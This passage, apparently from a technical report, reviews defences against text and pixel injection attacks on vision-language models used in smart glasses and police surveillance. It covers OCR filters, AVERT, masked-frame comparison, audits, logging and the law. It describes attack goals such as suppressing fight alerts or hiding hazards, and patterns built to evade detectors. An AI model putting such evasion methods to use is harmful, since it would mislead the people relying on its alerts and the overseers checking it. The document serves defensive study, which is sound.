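A typical filter starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which finds lettering in an image and converts it to text. A second program scores each piece of text for risk. The filter then masks or blurs the high-scoring areas and passes the altered frame to the VLM.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, built a filter of this kind for smart glasses. They used EasyOCR to find the text and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to rate from 0 to 1 how likely each piece was to act as a hostile instruction. The filter blurred any text that scored above 0.7.

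Both programs have to succeed. If OCR finds a share *d* of planted signs and the scorer flags a share *s* of those, the share that reaches the VLM unblurred is:

$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - d\,s$$

If each of the filter's two steps succeeds on 90% of signs, an invented figure, the filter misses 19% of them. The misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across frames, because if OCR fails to read a sign in one frame, it will probably fail in the next.

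The scorer is also a language model that reads untrusted text, so planted text could mislead it too. Anyone can download EasyOCR and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and test attacks on them.

The filter and the VLM may not read the same words. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used 300 images that each contained two overlapping texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People could read both, but six commercial models mostly read only the outlined text at 512 × 512 pixels and only the shaded text at 64 × 64. This is a perception gap, a difference between what people, software tools and the model notice in the same evidence. If the filter examines the original frame and the VLM receives a smaller copy, the filter could approve one text while the model reads another. Running OCR on the image the model receives would reduce this risk.

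### What the smart-glasses study found

Li and colleagues tested six attacks on someone wearing smart glasses. The attacker knew the type of scene but not the wearer's question. GPT-5.2 drafted short candidate texts, which the researchers tried on digital images before printing the most effective ones. They then gave twelve models more than 200 photographs that they had taken indoors with Meta smart glasses.

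Some of the texts were in Chinese or German, which the wearer might not understand. Others were in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Li and colleagues report that models could still read these texts but give no separate success rates, so it is unclear how well the filter handles either kind. An OCR program set up only for English could easily miss Chinese.

The table shows simple averages of the published results for the twelve models.

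| What the attacker wanted | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to analyse the scene | 34% | 4% |
| It gives the wrong exit direction | 37% | 3% |
| It overlooks a hazard such as stairs | 49% | 8% |
| It describes a person negatively | 25% | 3% |
| It gives a slanted account of an event | 12% | 2% |
| It uses offensive language | 7% | 0% |

Of these attacks, making the model overlook a hazard is the closest to making a surveillance system miss a fight. It was the most successful attack and the hardest to filter. The filter cut its success rate from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet.

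These are large improvements, but the samples were small. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests each comes from 26 photographs, so one photograph would change a rate by almost four percentage points. This part of the study also used bright photographs taken within 2 m, which favoured the attacker. That may be why several unfiltered rates reach 100%, although the paper's abstract gives 60% as the maximum in real settings.

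Li and colleagues expect the filter to do limited harm to the model's normal performance because it blurs selectively, but they publish no results for clean images. Their measure of success could also hide some of this harm. In the exit test, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the wrong direction. If the filter blurred the real exit sign along with the planted text, the model might give no direction at all, and that would count as a successful defence. The researchers also didn't test the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

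They built a second defence that works inside the VLM's image encoder. It compares the vectors for each part of the original image with those for the filtered copy. Where the two differ unusually, it moves the original vector towards the filtered one:

$$v_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\,v_i + \lambda_i\,\tilde{v}_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the original vector, ṽᵢ is the filtered one, and λᵢ depends on the difference between them, which Li and colleagues call drift. The aim is to weaken the text's influence without erasing that part of the picture.

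They tested this on two models and only on the exit task. Success fell from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same drops as with the filter alone. The detector also misses any sign that the filter's OCR misses, because the sign then appears in both images and there is no drift to detect.

### Switching off the parts that read text

Other methods look for the text's influence inside the model without relying on OCR for each frame. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked on CLIP, the caption-matching model that misleading stickers can fool. Many VLMs use an image encoder derived from CLIP. Each layer of the encoder runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the method tries to find the heads that respond mainly to writing.

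The researchers added words to the edges of 1,280 photographs, so they knew which patches contained text. For each head in the last fifth of the encoder, they chose many random directions in the space of its outputs. A direction can represent some feature of the image, such as the presence of lettering. They then calculated how much attention to each patch strengthened that feature:

$$a_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(V_j - F_i)$$

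*A*ᵢⱼ is the attention from position *i* to patch *j*, *V*ⱼ is the strength of the feature in that patch, and *F*ᵢ is the feature's average strength over all patches, weighted by attention. A patch gets a high value if the head attends to it and the feature is stronger there than average. The head's score is the share of the positive values that comes from text patches, adjusted for the number of such patches. By default, the method selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above the others in their layer.

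In CLIP, the method stops the selected heads from passing information from the patches to the image's overall summary. In a full VLM, it sets their output to zero. Finding the heads took less than a minute on one GPU and required no training, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

The method worked much better on CLIP than on VLMs. On RTA-100, a collection of about 1,000 images with misleading words, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 55% to 72%, while their accuracy on clean images fell by only half a point. Across seven VLMs, accuracy on attacked images rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points. These results don't support the abstract's description of the gains as substantial. The VLMs' accuracy on clean images also changed little, ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.6.

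This defence would therefore make more sense for a system that uses CLIP directly, like the robot that mistook stickers for objects, than for one like VESSI. Liu and colleagues tested it on fixed images, not against an attacker who adapted to it. They also didn't check whether the altered models could still read text that a user wanted, such as a number plate.

An encoder that can switch between reading and ignoring text would be more useful for investigations. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that takes a written instruction about what to represent. An operator could have it read text when searching for a license plate and ignore it when looking for a fight.

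### Testing whether an answer depends on a hidden pattern

OCR can't find a pixel attack, because the image contains no readable text. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against such attacks. It assumes that the attacker has full access to the VLM but doesn't know about the defence. The defender also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted commercial model couldn't add AVERT without the provider's help.

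AVERT begins by letting the model answer normally. It then examines each attention head for directions in which this image differs from clean ones. Besides the shift in the average, it looks for directions **u** with a high value of:

$$\lambda(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{C}(x)\,\mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{u}}$$

**C**(*x*) describes how strongly the current image activates each direction, and **B** describes the same for 273 clean images. A direction is unusually active if its ratio of current to clean activation is high. AVERT selects 16 to 64 of these directions out of 128 in each head, depending on the model.

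Removing them from every image would also damage good answers, so AVERT tests whether the answer depends on them:

$$s_{\text{LC}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\bigl[\ell_t(q)-\ell_t^{\perp}(q)\bigr], \qquad s_{\text{QI}} = \frac{1}{Jn}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_t(q'_j)-\ell_t(q)\bigr]$$

Here ℓₜ(*q*) is the logarithm of the probability of token *t* given the user's question, and ℓₜ<sup>⊥</sup>(*q*) is the same quantity after AVERT removes the unusual directions. The score *s*<sub>LC</sub> averages the three largest drops. For Qwen2-VL, the threshold is 3.59, so AVERT flags an answer if those three tokens become about 36 times less likely on average. The score *s*<sub>QI</sub> measures how likely the first four tokens remain under three unrelated questions, such as a simple sum, because an answer that fits any question probably wasn't a response to the user's.

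If either score is too high, the model answers again with the unusual directions removed. Otherwise AVERT returns the original answer.

Across four models and four kinds of pixel attack, including the one by Wang and colleagues described earlier, AVERT reduced the attacks' average success rate from 86–90% to at most 0.6%. The models kept at least 96% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Running a model with AVERT took 2.13 times as long as running it alone. The thresholds allow AVERT to flag about 5% of clean answers, which would be roughly 4,300 a day for each camera at one frame per second. These false alarms matter little if the model just answers again, but there would be far too many for an officer to check.

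Stopping the attacker's answer doesn't always restore the right one. Nguyen and colleagues tested AVERT on attacks that had worked on the undefended models, and it recovered a proper answer to the user's question in 60–70% of cases. Many of the failures came from questions about objects that were not in the picture. The repaired model was more likely to answer as if those objects were there, which would be a false alert in a surveillance system.

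The researchers also attacked Qwen2-VL with full knowledge of AVERT. Patterns designed to survive the removal step succeeded 25.8% of the time when the images were meant for many questions and 22.9% when they were meant for one. The single-question figure is more relevant to surveillance, where the operator's question stays the same. Single-question patterns designed to evade the two tests as well succeeded 14.6% of the time. They succeeded only 16.7% of the time without AVERT, so designing them to avoid detection had already made them much weaker.

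These attacks tried to force fixed text, links or tool calls. An attack that forces a one-word verdict would give the tests less to measure, and AVERT would need separate testing on it. Operators also shouldn't expect AVERT to stop a readable sign. The 273 clean images include scene text, documents and charts, so AVERT may not flag ordinary lettering as unusual.

Ordinary compression can also destroy a pixel pattern. Chang and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL from 94% to 4% by saving the images as JPEGs. Patterns designed to survive compression succeeded only 8% of the time. Compression is much simpler than AVERT, but it removes fine detail and leaves large lettering readable.

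### Some text should influence the verdict

The safest filter against planted text would mask all the text in a scene, but that would also remove license plates, uniform markings and shop names. It may even hide the main evidence of a crime, such as a threat written on a door.

Chang and colleagues call the underlying problem trust boundary confusion, meaning that a model can't reliably tell which text in a scene should influence it. In their picture-editing test with GPT-4o, they also measured how different defences affected misleading text and helpful text (copyright and no-change notices). The ranges in the table cover seven ways of presenting the text.

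| Defence | Misleading text changed the plan | Helpful text changed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29% | 17–65% |
| Conventional OCR extracts the text | 1–5% | 24–36% |
| A VLM extracts the text | 2–14% | 65–78% |
| Filter removes every embedded instruction or warning | 0% | 0% |
| Separate observation and judgement steps | 1–5% | 81–100% |

The filter that removes everything has the best result in the middle column, but it also made the agent ignore every legitimate notice, as the right-hand column shows.

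The last row is the researchers' own defence, which calls the same model three times. The first call lists any text or symbols in the image that might matter. The second compares this list with the user's request and some rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third carries out the task, following the text in the scene if it was labelled helpful and the user's request if it was labelled misleading.

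The first two steps are both necessary. When Chang and colleagues used only the observation step, misleading text became more effective against some models, with success rising from 6% to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12% to 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extracting the text drew the model's attention to it but didn't help the model decide what to do with it. With both steps, misleading text succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on all seven models tested. Helpful text worked in at least 90% of cases on every model except DeepSeek-VL, where it worked in 38%.

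The method was much weaker against pixel patterns, and 34–56% of those attacks still succeeded. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to defeat both the observation and judgement steps, but they didn't test an attack designed to do so. Since the same model performs both steps, one weakness might affect both.

Classifying scene text as either helpful or misleading also suits robots better than surveillance. If the judgement step labelled a written threat misleading, the system would tell the model to disregard evidence. A surveillance version should have a third option to report the text without acting on it.

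It would also need a way to judge who wrote the text, and the text's appearance may not help much. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 VLMs could read text almost perfectly and recognise its colour, but were poor at identifying font styles. A model might therefore miss lettering that looks wrong for an official notice.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the text

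An operator can keep the text and still measure its influence by running the model on both the full frame and a copy with the text masked. The filter should mask all the text it finds in the copy, because a risk score may miss text that influences the model. The second run is necessary only when OCR finds text, so frames without text need little extra computation.

Suppose the question is whether a frame shows a fight.

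| Full frame | Text masked | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The text didn't determine the answer | Raise the alert |
| No | Yes | The text suppressed an alert, or the mask confused the model | Review urgently |
| Yes | No | The text caused a false alert, or it is relevant evidence | Keep the alert and show the text beside it |
| No | No | There was no fight, the model missed it, or OCR missed the text | No alert, but check how the odds changed |

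A change from No to Yes deserves the most attention because the original system would have raised no alert. Before sending the frame to an officer, the software can blur an area of the same size that contains no text and run the model again. If this also changes the answer to Yes, the model is probably reacting to the blur. The operator should still log the result, because an answer that depends on a small blur isn't reliable.

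A text's influence can also be strong without changing the verdict. If the operator can obtain the model's probabilities, the software can calculate how much masking changes the odds of a Yes:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid v_{\text{masked}})\,/\,p(\text{No}\mid v_{\text{masked}})}{p(\text{Yes}\mid v)\,/\,p(\text{No}\mid v)}$$

Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 2% on the full frame and 45% on the masked one, with the rest going to No. Both verdicts are No, but *R* is about 40. This frame deserves review more than one where the probability of Yes rises from 48% to 52%, even though masking changes the verdict only in the latter case.

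How much work this creates depends mostly on harmless text. Suppose 200 frames show a fight behind a hostile sign. A model that normally detects a quarter of such frames would raise 50 alerts, and a sign that suppresses 90% of them leaves five. If the filter finds and masks the sign in 80% of frames, and masking restores the original answer, the comparison recovers 36 of the 45 lost alerts. If masking also changes the answer from No to Yes in 1% of 10,000 ordinary frames that contain text, the operator has 136 frames to review, and only about a quarter of them show a fight. These rates are invented, but they show why an operator should measure disagreements on ordinary footage first. Grouping frames that contain the same sign would reduce the work considerably.

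The masked verdict should supplement the original rather than replace it. A system that alerts on a Yes from either run makes alerts harder to suppress but produces more false ones. Requiring a Yes from both reduces false alerts but lets an attacker hide an event by changing either verdict to No.

The comparison also has to suit the question. If an officer wants to know which plate is on a van, masking the plate removes the answer. The software could instead mask only the other text, to test whether a nearby sign affected the reading.

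### A false claim can look like ordinary text

An instruction detector will probably miss a plain false claim, such as a council contractor's name on someone else's van. With a scorer like the one Li and colleagues used, lowering the threshold enough to catch the false name would also blur the same lettering on the contractor's real vans.

A model can sometimes reject a claim because the picture contradicts it. In one demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a sign said a rooftop was safe for a drone to land on, but people were standing on it. The unprotected model chose that roof, while the version with observation and judgement steps noticed the conflict and chose another. The contractor's van creates no such conflict, because a real one would look the same.

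The masked comparison can show that the name changed the verdict from suspicious to harmless. It would show the same for a genuine contractor, whose name is a good reason to change the verdict. To tell a genuine contractor from an impostor, someone has to check information from outside the frame, such as the vehicle's registration or the council's list of contractors.

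## Human review and independent checks

Companies that sell AI to the police often answer concerns about errors by saying that an officer checks the output. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that vendors and some police agencies describe these tools as assistants whose output officers must review, verify and approve. This review can keep a planted sign or note from deciding a case only if the officer sees the affected evidence, notices that something is wrong and is willing to overrule the model.

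Officers who review alerts can catch false alerts but not missed events. An officer who opens the footage after a sign triggers a false alert will see that there was no fight. When a sign suppresses an alert, the officer has nothing to review, and a camera whose alerts have stopped looks the same on screen as one on a quiet street. The officers' corrections don't reveal the problem either, because they cover only false alerts.

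An officer who checks an investigation assistant's list has the same difficulty. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, warns in the same article that police and prosecutors would have to work backwards from the AI's answer to see whether it is accurate. This can clear someone the assistant listed by mistake, but it is a poor way to find someone who is missing from the list because of planted text.

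### What tools, examiners and models each notice

Even a person who opens the evidence can miss what the model read because of a perception gap. Breitinger and colleagues define this gap by comparing software tools, human examiners and models as readers. Planted content is *visible* to a reader who notices it in routine work, *hidden* if the reader processes it but can't judge it from that alone, and *unreachable* if the reader can't examine it at all. A gap exists when the same content, concealed in the same way, has a different status for different readers.

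In the example workflow in their table, the tools extract text and metadata but don't run OCR, and the examiner looks at documents as they appear on screen.

| Planted content | Tools | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in a document, or a file name | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Document text that blends into the page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| A photograph's metadata | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the software passes it on as text |
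| Words in a picture | Unreachable | Visible | Visible only to a vision model |
| Faint words in a picture | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible |
| Look-alike characters | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible, unless the software standardises them |
| A pixel pattern | Unreachable | Hidden | Hidden |

A row is dangerous when the model reads something that the examiner doesn't. The row on faint words in a picture applies only to a vision model, because the text-only model that the workflow supposedly uses couldn't read them. The entries also depend on the tools used. An examiner who reads the text that Autopsy extracts, instead of the document on screen, will see the words that blend into the page.

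Examiners can also miss a wrong location in a photograph's metadata, because it may look plausible until somebody compares it with the scene, and they don't make that comparison in routine review. A model that receives both the metadata and the image could notice the conflict and report it.

People read more of the overlapping text than the models did in images tested by İncidelen and colleagues. At 512 × 512 pixels, ten volunteers with no time limit read both the outlined and the shaded text completely in 96% of the images. None of the six GPT, Gemini and Claude models read the shaded text correctly in more than 1% of the images.

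Telling the models that there was a second text hardly helped. With that prompt, the two Gemini models returned nearly two texts per image on average, but the second was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the real one. A reviewer who asks a model whether it missed any writing may therefore get an invented answer. The study used one lettering style, and it tested only reading, so it doesn't show which text a model would follow. But resizing changed which text the models read, so reviewers should open both the original image and the copy the model received.

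With a large sign in a street, the risk comes mainly from frames that nobody opens, because an officer who opens the frame can usually read the sign too.

### When reviewers trust the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

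Fingerprint examiners use software that compares an unknown print with a database and lists the most similar prints, best match first. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 such lists during their normal work and changed the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. An attacker who gets the wrong van to the top of an AI assistant's list of matches could exploit the same tendency.

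A confidence score can affect how similar two faces seem without changing whom people identify. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's face with three similar faces, each randomly assigned a score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants gave the face with the highest score an average of 4.21 and the face with the lowest 3.20. But the 110 people who chose a face split about evenly among the three scores.

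In a second task, the three faces came with random personal details instead of scores. Participants most often picked the person who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. A false claim in a record may therefore mislead the reviewing officer as well as the model. These results call for some caution because the participants weren't trained examiners, and only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check.

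Trained people may be better at resisting bad advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the general public, after adjustment for factors such as age and performance in practice rounds. Experience with AI had no clear effect.

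One countermeasure is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores from the list of candidate matches and shuffling it. Officers would lose the time the system saves if they judged every frame before seeing its answer, but they can do this for a sample.

### Auditing the frames that raised no alert

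To find suppressed alerts, somebody has to look at frames that the system rejected. At one frame per second, a camera supplies 86,400 frames a day. Suppose that planted text wrongly suppressed *K* of the *N* frames under audit, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one suppressed frame is:

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

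The counts in the table are invented and include 20 suppressed frames in one day. The second row assumes that 2,000 frames contain text and that all 20 suppressed frames are among them. The third row assumes that the 20 frames are consecutive.

| Audit | Frames checked | Chance of including a suppressed frame |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole day | 1,000 | 21% |
| Random sample of frames with text | 200 | 88% |
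| Every 20th frame | 4,320 | 100% |

Concentrating on frames with text makes the audit smaller and more effective, as long as OCR finds the text. If OCR can't read the attacker's sign, none of the 20 frames will be selected, so the operator should also sample some frames without detected text. If a camera faces a shop, every frame contains the shop's name and would be selected. A person could approve a list of the permanent signs, and the software could then select only frames with new lettering.

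Sampling a suppressed frame helps only if the reviewer recognises the event in it. If reviewers recognise 70% of such events, the 88% chance falls to about 77%. Rare events make this harder. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that airport screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare. Many airports therefore project pictures of fictional threats onto real X-ray images, which gives screeners more practice and feedback and lets managers measure their performance. A police auditor could similarly add staged incidents to the review queue, label them in the log and count how many the reviewers catch.

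An audit can also find no suppressed frames when some exist. If 28 of the 2,000 frames were suppressed, a check of 200 would miss all 28 about 5% of the time. An audit at the end of the day comes too late to send a patrol, but it may preserve footage that the operator would otherwise delete.

### Checks that don't share the model's weakness

A second check adds little if the same text defeats both. The chance that two checks fail together is:

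$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails})\,P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

Suppose a sign misleads each of two models 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, it misleads both 9% of the time. If the second model fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, it misleads both 24% of the time.

**A second VLM** is easy to add but may share the first one's weakness. İncidelen and colleagues tested six models from three companies, and all six had the same blind spot. In the tool-call tests by Chen and colleagues, however, injections developed on one model often failed on another. An operator should therefore measure how often the same attack fools both models. The second model also has to examine the original frame, because the first model's description may repeat the attacker's claim.

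**A conventional object detector** has no instruction channel, so a written order can't direct it. Writing may still mislead a detector built on CLIP, because a sticky note can mislead CLIP even though CLIP doesn't follow instructions. A detector trained on a fixed list of objects is a better choice, but it may recognise only people and movement, not a fight. The operator could send a frame to review when the detector finds several people moving quickly at close range and the VLM answers No. This rule would also flag dancing and football, so it needs testing on ordinary footage.

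**Another camera** helps if the planted text faces only one way. In Ling and colleagues' driving tests, printed instructions rarely worked when the camera viewed them from 60°. A camera on the opposite side of a doorway might not capture the text, but someone can print the same words on the front and back of a jacket. If the same AI model analyzes both feeds, text that is readable in both is likely to mislead it each time.

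The original record is the best check on a false claim. An officer can open the photograph instead of relying on its caption, listen to the emergency call instead of reading the summary, or ask the council whether it employs the contractor. This takes time, so it makes most sense before a stop, an arrest or a decision to drop a lead. The officer also has to confirm that the second source is independent, because two database entries may repeat the same caller's claim.

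### Running a known injection before casework

Breitinger and colleagues suggest giving the system a known test instruction before it processes any evidence, though they didn't test this method. If the model follows the instruction, the examiner knows that this combination of model, software, prompt and tools is vulnerable. Repeating the test continuously could also reveal when an update has made the system easier to mislead.

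A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. An injection that works 5% of the time has only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs, and a tester needs 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the result applies only to the exact text tested. The test set should include both false claims and instructions, placed on signs in images and in notes in files. It should also change over time, since a developer can train a model to resist familiar examples without making it much safer against new ones.

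The tester should run these checks in a separate case with dummy evidence. Planting test text in a live case would contaminate the file, and a later search might retrieve the text.

### What to log for a disputed verdict

A person who contests a match, or asks why a camera missed an assault, needs to know what the model received and how the software handled its answer. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the prompt along with each retrieved record's identifier, rank, source and hash. They also recommend recording where outside text appeared in the model's input and whether OCR text disagrees with an image's caption. Their position paper doesn't measure how many attacks such a log would reveal. The table adapts their advice to a surveillance system and adds the steps that follow the model's answer.

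| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| The original footage or file, with its hash | Whether the evidence has changed |
| The exact image and text given to the model | Whether resizing, cropping or filtering affected the answer |
| The prompt, question, schema and any random markers | What the operator asked |
| Retrieved records, with their sources and order | Which planted text could have reached the model |
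| The model's version and settings | Whether an expert can repeat the run |
| The raw answer, its probabilities, the parsed verdict and the threshold | Whether the model or the surrounding software caused the result |
| Tool calls, with the origin of each value | How a claim led to an action |
| Who reviewed the result, what they saw and what they decided | Whether anybody checked independently |

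An investigator could answer only some of these questions from VESSI's published log fields. Cavasin and colleagues record the prompt's readability and the graphics card's power draw, but not a hash of the image or the model's exact version. The software saves frames only for alerts, so anyone investigating a false No depends on the source video still existing.

At 32 bytes each, hashes for a day's frames need about 2.8 megabytes, while the frames themselves would need 8.6 gigabytes at an assumed 100 kilobytes each. But a hash can only verify a frame that somebody has kept, so the operator should keep the footage for at least as long as people have to challenge a decision.

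According to The Spokesman-Review, Flock said in a May blog post that its permanent audit logs help identify improper access. Such a log can expose an officer who misuses a search, but it doesn't show why a model left a vehicle out of the results. A full log also contains the attacker's text, so anyone who uses another model to analyse it must treat that text as untrusted.

### What the law requires

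Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop them. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate. The two people check only matches that the system reports, so they would not see a match that planted text had suppressed.

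Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Planted text could count as such an input. Both articles were postponed in 2026 and apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes remote biometric identification and tools that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence. It may not cover a system that detects fights without identifying anyone.

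California and Utah laws require disclosure when police reports are written with generative AI and add safeguards for accuracy and oversight, according to The Spokesman-Review. California's law, SB 524, also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. A defence lawyer could compare that draft with the footage and the final report to see whether a planted claim ended up in the final version. Neither law helps when a system raises no alert and nobody writes a report.
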